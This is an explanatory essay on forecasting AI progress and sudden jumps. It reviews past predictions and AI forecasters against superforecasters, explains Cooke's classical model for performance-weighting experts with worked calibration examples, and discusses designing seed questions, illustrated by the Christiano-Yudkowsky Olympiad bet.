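Kokotajlo's forecasting record predates *AI 2027*. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each year in turn. He goes through the results in an interview with Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

Many of the technical predictions came true. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would follow from text predictors, that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine several models into what he called "bureaucracies", now known as agent systems. The essay also predicted that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. Kokotajlo said he had asked at each stage what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with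 the exact years.

The essay did worse on politics and culture. It predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split between ideological camps, with separate technology for each. Kokotajlo said his propaganda forecast was basically wrong, though the true amount is hard to know. Some of the essay's technical forecasts were also wrong. New chip factories took longer to build than Kokotajlo expected, and companies trained agents mainly on mathematics, coding and research tasks instead of games. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that AI matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than the essay predicted.

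Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo argues that forecasters can extrapolate steady trends in technical progress but have no such trends for politics. On this view, Kokotajlo's opinion deserves more weight on what AI will be able to do than on how governments will react.

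His record is weaker evidence about jumps. He reasoned from one obvious step to the next, a method that predicts steady progress, and it worked because progress was fairly steady. People also remember this essay, like Szilard's patent, because it came true, but most detailed stories about the future don't. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of being right (0.8^10).

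### Sceptics' predictions

Sceptics should face the same test, and some have made claims specific enough to check. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few people in July 2025 to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so Schmidt was right and Marcus was badly wrong.

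The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues described the exchange as recent. By summer 2026, AI systems had come close enough to matching top forecasters that Cowen's prediction looked much better than Silver's.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville has publicly changed his mind about language models. In 2025 he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and that he suspected they were the wrong tool for the job. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he still thinks the first claim was probably true when he made it, but he has dropped the suspicion, partly because models began to solve open problems in mathematics. He now works with a company that builds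 AI forecasters, so he has an interest in his new view.

Other sceptical predictions have not yet been resolved. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, predicts that human-level AI is about a decade away, and AI Forecast Ledger lists this prediction as pending. Lunt, who thinks *AI 2027* is far too aggressive, published rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that readers can check them.

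Someone who had rejected every prediction on AI Forecast Ledger's settled list would have been right four times out of five. A person who always rejects bold claims, the opposite of one who predicts a jump every year, will nearly always score well but will miss every jump.

Many statements on both sides can't be scored. Amodei's claim that AI "may" write all code within a year is compatible with any result, and so is a critic's remark that AI is overhyped. A prediction needs a date and an outcome that an outsider could check, and a probability makes it more informative. The annual State of AI Report counts 53% of its 59 graded forecasts since 2018 as hits. That hit rate would mean its writers were well calibrated if they thought each forecast had an even chance, but badly overconfident if they thought each was 90% likely.

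### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI forecasting systems avoid some of these problems. They will give a probability for any question, and thousands of their answers resolve within months. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process.

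In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms, where people forecast events. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

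"Indistinguishable" means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy, so a small difference in either direction could still exist. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

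Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems may be repeating market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based sources. Before one decision in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the AI's forecast fell below 90%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. On a single question, the gap between 100% and 90% changes the Brier score by only 0.01.

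A separate series of contests avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In FutureEval, Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best systems has done against ten professionals:

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
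| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so zero is a tie. A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did (*e*^−0.2 = 0.82). At −0.3, the difference is 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but that is not true of the 2026 results.

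Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI has not clearly beaten it yet, but it reached approximate parity two years before the earliest of those dates. Unusually, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, perhaps because forecasting is their own field.

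### AI forecasters on AI progress

Forecasters' skill on ordinary questions has not carried over to questions about AI. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the early summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though the result still awaits formal validation. Some experts doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI questions, and one result can't settle the matter. But the error is in the same direction as those of the human panels.

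The systems may have learned their caution from humans. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions, but it would make a bot less likely to predict a jump. Systems that look up market prices and published forecasts will also pick up any mistakes in them. And a model learns about AI largely from text written before its training ended, so it may underestimate what newer models can do.

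Planners often need conditional forecasts too, such as how likely a jump would be if companies doubled their spending. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Agreement between AI forecasters is also less reassuring than agreement between people with different backgrounds. All ten leading outside bot makers who answered a survey after FutureEval's spring 2026 contest used some version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts. Systems like these share much of their training and often use the same news, so if the underlying model underestimates AI, all of them probably will.

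If a warning from one system is twice as likely when a jump is coming as when it is not, ten independent warnings multiply the odds of a jump by 1,024 (2^10). Ten warnings from systems that are effectively copies of one another only double the odds. Real systems fall between these extremes because their developers use different prompts, searches and combinations of models. The same applies when all ten systems forecast no jump.

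Adding more systems can make the result worse. In FutureEval's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, while the team of ten scored −0.3. Many of the extra bots were probably weaker forecasters, but if their errors had been independent, more of those errors should have cancelled out.

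## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Anyone who organises an expert panel or combines AI forecasters has to decide whose forecasts to include and how much weight to give each. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It scores experts on test questions from their own field, called seed questions, and gives more weight to those who score well. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to check against data.

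The Classical Model is designed for quantities rather than events that either happen or don't. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that Cooke also proposed a version for events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. To apply the usual version to AI, an organiser would have to ask experts for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark in two years' time, rather than whether a jump will occur.

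### From ranges to a calibration score

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a seed question divide the possible answers into four bins. If the percentiles are right, the expected shares of true answers in the bins, from lowest to highest, are

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin and divides by the number of questions, *N*, to get the observed shares, *s*. A quantity called relative information measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

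I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ), summed over the four bins,

where an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Multiplying it by 2*N* gives a statistic that approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, provided that the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are numerous and independent. (There are three degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth.) The expert's calibration score is the probability that luck alone would produce a statistic at least this large. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is a very unlikely excuse.

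Suppose experts A and B each answer 20 seed questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A's shares equal the expected ones, so every logarithm is zero, the statistic is zero and the calibration score is 1. For B,

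I(*s*, *p*) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) = 0.631.

The statistic is 2 × 20 × 0.631, or about 25.2. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that value with a probability of 0.000014. B's 90% ranges missed 11 true answers when they should have missed two.

Counting in four bins also catches bias. If an expert's counts are 1, 1, 17 and 1, the 90% ranges contain 18 of the 20 answers, as they should, but nearly all the answers are above the expert's median estimates. The calibration score is 0.0006. A forecaster who kept underestimating AI progress, as most of the panels did, could therefore lose nearly all weight even if none of their ranges were too narrow.

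The independence assumption could cause problems for AI questions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that a general speedup will push all 20 benchmarks above their 95th percentiles together. If that happens, the counts are 0, 0, 0 and 20, and the calibration score is about 10⁻²⁵, because the formula treats the result as 20 separate failures even though the expert gave it a 5% chance.

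### How information and calibration become a weight

An expert can be well calibrated and still not be much help, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The classical model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst first sets a full range for each question. It runs from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, or to the true answer if that lies outside, with an extra 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of this full range that lies in the expert's bin *i*, the information score for the question is

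Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ).

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the full range gets an information score of zero. On a question about a percentage, where the full range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Answering 40, 50 and 60 makes the range half as wide and raises the score to 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions. The true answers have almost no effect on the information score, so experts can score as highly as they like by giving very narrow ranges.

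What stops them is the way the two scores combine. An expert's weight before scaling is

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 100%. The table adds an expert C, whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and supposes that each expert's ranges are about as wide on every question as on the one shown:

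| Expert | Calibration | Typical answer | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 44% |
| B | 0.000014 | 49.5, 50, 50.5 | 3.82 | 0.00005 | 0.004% |
| C | 0.62 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 56% |

C gets more weight than A because C's ranges are half as wide and its calibration is nearly as good. B's ranges are 40 times narrower than A's, yet B gets almost no weight. Halving a range adds at most about 0.6 to the information score, and B would need an information score of about 40,000 to match A's weight, which would take more than 60,000 halvings. Colson and Cooke report the same imbalance within real panels, where information scores typically vary by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

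The cut-off is there to encourage experts to state what they really believe. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that with a cut-off, experts who answer enough questions maximize their expected weight by doing so. The proof doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.000014 keeps all three experts, 0.62 keeps A and C, and 1 keeps only A. For each cut-off, the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information.

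Weighting experts by their Brier scores would be simpler, but Cooke (2013) objects in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score worse than one who isn't. In the paper's example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly 5% of the 5% days, 15% of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17).

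Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. Cooke's objection is stronger when the probabilities are used directly in a risk calculation, because events given a 5% probability then need to happen about 5% of the time. A planner who wants to know which AI developments are coming, and can correct for forecasters' habitual caution, might reasonably favour the Brier score.

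### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe a use of the method in a study of invasive species that ships had brought into North America's Great Lakes. The nine experts were academics, consultants and government scientists. They answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which official reports had not yet published. The 41 target questions included what the same figures would have been if the species had never arrived, which nobody can observe.

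All nine experts had worked extensively on the subject, but their calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to less than 0.00000001. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges on the target questions had the worst calibration, and the one who gave the widest had the best. The method gave the best-calibrated expert 65% of the weight, another expert 35% and the other seven nothing. This combination had a calibration score of 0.93, the highest possible with 13 questions, compared with 0.04 for equal weights.

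The choice of weights made less difference to the study's conclusions. The median damage estimates were similar either way, so a planner who wanted only a best guess could have skipped the scoring. But the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

### Results across 33 panels, then 49

The Great Lakes panel was one of 33 that Colson and Cooke studied, on subjects that included volcanoes, terrorism and child health insurance. They counted experts as statistically accurate if their calibration score was above 0.05, the usual level below which statisticians reject a hypothesis. Of the 320 experts, 87 passed and about a third scored below 0.0001. A fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05, though about two-thirds had at least two.

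Equal weights did much better than most individuals. Averaging people who disagree produces a wide range that usually contains the truth, so no equally weighted combination had a calibration score below 0.04. Performance weights mainly made the combined ranges narrower. They produced a higher information score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 panels, a higher calibration score in 26, and a higher product of the two scores in 31.

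These wins are not a fair test, because analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. The natural test would be to score the forecasts on the target questions, but panels are usually convened because nobody can observe those answers. Analysts later obtained the answers for only two of the 45 panels in Cooke's original database and for none of the 33.

Researchers have therefore turned to cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the combined answers on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights. For a panel with ten seed questions, they tested all 45 possible sets of eight and averaged the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result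 that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 panels with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the 0.05 test. In cross-validation, performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels, and their score (calibration multiplied by information) was typically 1.63 times as high.

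But this advantage depends on multiplying the two scores together. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. Giving up some calibration for a narrower range makes sense for most engineering problems, since both calibration scores are acceptable and the narrower range is more useful. It makes less sense for someone preparing for an AI jump, because the jump would be in the tail of the distribution and a narrower range may exclude it.

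The gain in best guesses was also modest. Cooke and colleagues compared the medians of the combined distributions with the true answers. From their figures, the typical error was about 12% smaller with performance weights than with equal weights.

They also tested whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts' scores. For each panel, they made 1,000 scrambled versions by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among its members. If luck explained everything, a real panel should look like its scrambled versions. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, while luck would produce only two or three such panels. This suggests that some experts are better at giving ranges, at least across one set of seed questions. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth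 of panels, where equal weights would lose nothing.

### Clemen's challenge and Cooke's reply

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights help on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 panels he examined. At even odds, they would do at least that well 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same technique on more of the early panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they expanded the sample to 40.

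Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses include one more head than tails, which favours the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of heads becomes

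0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The combination therefore gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head, because every removal shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the missing question. Over ten tosses, performance weights appear about a hundred times worse than equal weights ((0.32/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01), although the two are identical.

The coin example exaggerates a real bias. Its two experts are exactly tied, so a single toss swings the weights, and it uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model does. Where one expert is clearly better, removing a question changes little. Cooke's case is stronger because performance weights also did better when researchers held back larger groups of questions. He split the seed questions of 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights did better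 in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split in 62 datasets, and performance weights did better in 45.

The two sides also disagree about the calculations. Cooke reports that Lin and Cheng's scores often differ greatly from the published ones, and that six of their 28 panels can't be matched to any in the database. The program that produced the favourable results also had minor errors, which its users corrected after publication. Most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and his collaborators. Hanea and Nane, who support the method, acknowledge that some specialists in expert judgment do not accept it. They cite Bolger and Rowe, who argued in 2015 that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights help.

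### Too few test questions

Most panels use about ten seed questions, which is too few to measure calibration precisely. Five per cent of ten is half a question, so even the best possible split of answers across the four bins (1, 4, 4 and 1) scores only 0.83, and a score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges for ten questions. One of them gave exactly the right median on four questions and scored 0.39 instead of 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two good scores.

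With few questions, a bad expert can also score well by luck. Cooke calculated that a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on five seed questions and a 14% chance on ten. His rule of thumb is that 20 questions are enough to distinguish severe overconfidence from good calibration, but even 50 are too few to distinguish good calibration from mild overconfidence, where the ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

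The weights can depend on a single test question. In a European and American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, eight experts answered 23 test questions. One expert received 77% of the weight and another received 23%. When Cooke removed the questions one at a time, the first expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of those eight ranged from zero to 100%.

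Cooke and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that cross-validation supports "the performance weighting method, but not a specific PW [performance-weighted] combination". An organiser who uses the method on many panels can expect to gain from it on average, but one who runs a single panel on AI can't be sure that the right experts got the most weight. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a day-long workshop with up to 35 target questions.

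### One expert with all the weight

The method often gives most of the panel no weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels in the original database. The same happened in 13 to 15 of the 33 later panels, depending on the version of the weights. Experts who have given up a day may resent having their answers ignored, and an organisation may not want to tell the public that its estimate came from one person.

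Cooke replies that an expert with zero weight can still be useful. Often the expert was good, but adding that person would only have diluted the answers of someone better. Experts with no weight also help to set the full range for each question, which affects everyone's information score. Hanea and Nane describe another ice-sheet study in which only two experts had any weight. Removing one of the zero-weight experts from the panel cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

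Concentrating weight on one expert didn't hurt accuracy in the cross-validation tests. Where the combination was the same as the best expert, performance weights typically scored 2.0 times as high as equal weights on the product of calibration and information, compared with 1.4 times elsewhere. The quality of the best expert mattered most. The ratio was 2.1 if that person's calibration score was above 0.5 and only 1.2 otherwise, so a panel without an outstanding member has little to gain from performance weights.

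In a real estate study in Cooke and Goossens's database, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a Dutch investment firm predicted office rents, and one manager received all the weight. That manager's calibration score was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for equal weights, but the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true rents on the seed questions than the manager's were. The classical model does not score experts on how close their medians are to the true values, so a planner who needs a single number may be better off with equal weights even when the calibration scores favour one person.

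Concentrating weight on a few experts is riskier when they are forecasting a jump. Suppose nine experts see a 2% chance that a benchmark result will exceed some very high score, while a tenth, who has seen an unpublished experiment, sees a 40% chance. Equal weights give 5.8%. If the classical model gives all the weight to one person, the result is either 2% or 40%, depending on seed questions that may have nothing to do with the experiment. The method's accuracy depends on how closely the seed questions relate to the target question, so the hardest part of applying it to AI is finding seed questions that bear on jumps.

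### Seniority, citations and peer ratings

Weighting experts by reputation would be much easier than writing and scoring seed questions. Colson and Cooke review several attempts to do so. Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked members of six expert panels to rate one another. The ratings were related to years of experience and publication records, but not to how well people performed. Aspinall and Cooke (2013) also found that experts' rankings of their colleagues did not correspond well to rankings by score.

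Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) weighted experts by how often other scientists had cited them and found that the combined estimates could have "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy. They also found no support for restricting panels to people with an established publication record.

There are few studies, and a prominent scientist may still know more about the subject than anyone else on the panel. But the classical model tests the narrower skill of knowing how uncertain to be, and researchers are seldom rewarded for that. A scientist can become famous for one correct theory without ever learning how often their 90% ranges contain the truth. An organiser can use reputation to decide which AI experts to invite, but has little evidence for weighting their forecasts by it.

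## Choosing test questions that bear on jumps

A seed question is useful only if people who answer it well also tend to answer the target question well. This often holds when the two questions are of the same kind. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, cites growing evidence that forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate. But a jump in AI is a different kind of event from an election, and in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to views about long-run risk.

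Habits that win short-run contests may make long-run forecasts worse. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next month but perhaps a bad one for the next decade. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2%, and there is a 67% chance that 20 years will pass without one (0.98^20).

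To test skill at forecasting jumps, a seed question should ask how far a measure will depart from its trend, not just what its value will be. Answering it should require the same kind of evidence as the target question, such as early experimental results, and it should cover a similar length of time. The experts must also be unable to look up the answer. Few questions meet all these conditions, because a question about the next ten years usually takes ten years to resolve, so an organiser has to combine questions that each meet some of them.

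### Where to find seed questions

Next year's benchmark scores are the easiest source of test questions. Such questions test knowledge of the field and resolve quickly, but in most years a forecaster can do well on them by extending the trend. It helps to also ask for the chance of an unusually high score, such as one more than three years ahead of trend. The question writer also has to specify which version of the test counts. For FrontierMath, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* promised that if the problems changed, it would try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems a year later.

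Questions about when AI will reach a named milestone are closer to the abilities that planners care about. But steady progress can pass a milestone suddenly, as when gradually improving aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic in 1919. A forecaster who gets the date right may have expected a jump or just fast, continuous progress.

Past trends make good test questions because their outcomes are already known. An organiser can take a historical series, such as bridge spans, remove the labels, cut it off at some year and ask experts for a range for the next record. The series could come from the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied. The set should include many trends without sudden jumps, or an expert who always predicts a jump will score best. Removing the labels stops experts from using what they know about a field, so some cases should come with related measurements, such as the growing range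 of aeroplanes.

Future advances in other technologies, such as batteries or rockets, are less likely to share a cause with one another. Questions about them are also a good way to check whether a forecaster raises false alarms. But a tendency to expect more progress can help in one field and hurt in another. In the XPT, experts' higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

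### A sample set

A panel on AI jumps might use a set like this:

| Question | Number | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for the best score on an AI test in a year's time | 5 | Knowledge of the field, and whether the ranges leave room for surprises |
| Chance that a single model will put the Epoch Capabilities Index two years ahead of its trend within a year | 1 | Belief in a jump, as opposed to fast but steady progress |
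| Chance that AI will reach a named milestone within two years | 4 | Judgment about which obstacles are nearly solved |
| Range for a large model's score, given unpublished results from smaller versions | 5 | Skill at reading early experiments |
| Range for the next record in an unlabelled historical trend | 10 | Sense of how often and how far trends break |
| Chance that another technology will move ten years ahead of its trend within two years | 10 | Tendency to raise false alarms |

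The questions about smaller models test skill at interpreting experiments, the advantage practitioners are most likely to have, because everyone sees the same results. Access to experiments also matters, but it is harder to test. Several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so their scores leave out the forecasts they know most about.

An organiser should look at the scores for each type of question separately. In a single total, the 20 questions about other technologies would outweigh the 15 about AI, even though the AI questions are more relevant.

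### How many questions it takes

Rare events are slow to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose jumps happen on 20% of questions, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 5%. Each jump multiplies the odds in favour of the 20% forecaster by 4 (0.20/0.05). Each question without a jump multiplies them by 0.84 (0.80/0.95), which slightly favours the 5% forecaster. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per question is

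0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) = 0.14.

Each question has an expected log-likelihood ratio of 0.14. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 21 independent questions (3.0/0.14).

That figure is only an average, and the result of any one set of 21 questions depends heavily on luck:

| Jumps in 21 questions | Chance | Odds in favour of the 20% forecaster |
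|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 18% | Below 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 19% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 22% | 14 to 1 |
| 5 or more | 41% | 65 to 1 or higher |

The organiser has less than a 50% chance of reaching 20 to 1, and the evidence favours the wrong person nearly one time in five.

Large historical jumps are much rarer than this, with around a 1% chance per measure over ten years. If one forecaster correctly says 1% and another says 0.25%, the average gain per question falls to 0.0064, and the number of ten-year questions needed rises to about 470. Organisers therefore have to ask about smaller departures from trend, which happen more often, and accept that skill at predicting them may not carry over to large jumps.

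Ranges give more information per question, because every true answer falls either inside or outside the range. Even so, a ten-question test can miss severe overconfidence. Cooke's overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time, would fail the 0.05 calibration test only 36% of the time with five questions and 54% with ten.

### Why benchmark questions are not independent

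The figure of 21 assumes that the questions are independent. AI benchmarks are far from independent, because one new model can raise the record on many of them at once. Companies also copy one another's methods, so an advance at one soon affects scores elsewhere. Forecasters' errors on different benchmarks also move together, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

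If every pair among *n* questions has a correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, 21 benchmark questions are worth only three (21/7). Adding more hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or 3.3. A hundred benchmarks from the same year would still not be enough to separate the two forecasters.

Spreading the questions over time works better. If each year's questions were worth three independent ones and the years were unrelated, it would take seven years to collect the equivalent of 21 independent questions. In practice it would take longer, because a change in the pace of progress can last for several years. This is the main reason to include questions about other technologies, even though they are less relevant.

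### The Olympiad forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find a test question for their long dispute over sudden progress. In November 2021 they discussed whether AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives both forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%".

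Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting slightly different things. Yudkowsky first gave his number for the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to make their AI public before the contest. He thought this condition was foolish and restated his forecast as the chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". That could include a system built after the 2025 contest, which Christiano's version excluded. On the prediction site Manifold, traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems would count. Christiano eventually told them he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

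In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company's model worked under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Neither model would have counted under the Grand Challenge's original rule, because neither was public.

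Christiano had decided in advance to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two (0.16/0.08). A planner who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Yudkowsky may have lost some credit by saying "at least". Christiano had urged him to name a higher number if he believed one, and a forecast of 32% would have raised the factor in his favour to four.

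Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight, as Christiano originally suggested, may be too much. Christiano later wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. Both considered a gold medal unlikely. If 16% was the right probability, it would take about 87 independent questions like this one to favour Yudkowsky by 20 to 1.

The medal is even weaker evidence about jumps. Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden one, from 30% to 50%. But he also thought the question provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs. There was also little past trend to extend.

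Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal did not require a new ability. On a difficulty scale used by the American team's coach, the five problems that the new models solved were rated between 5 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and neither new model solved it. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and another Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Because the 2025 contest had five problems that were easy enough for the models and one that was far too hard, a fairly small improvement was enough for gold.

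Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that, so AI's failure on the sixth problem doesn't show that Christiano was the better forecaster.

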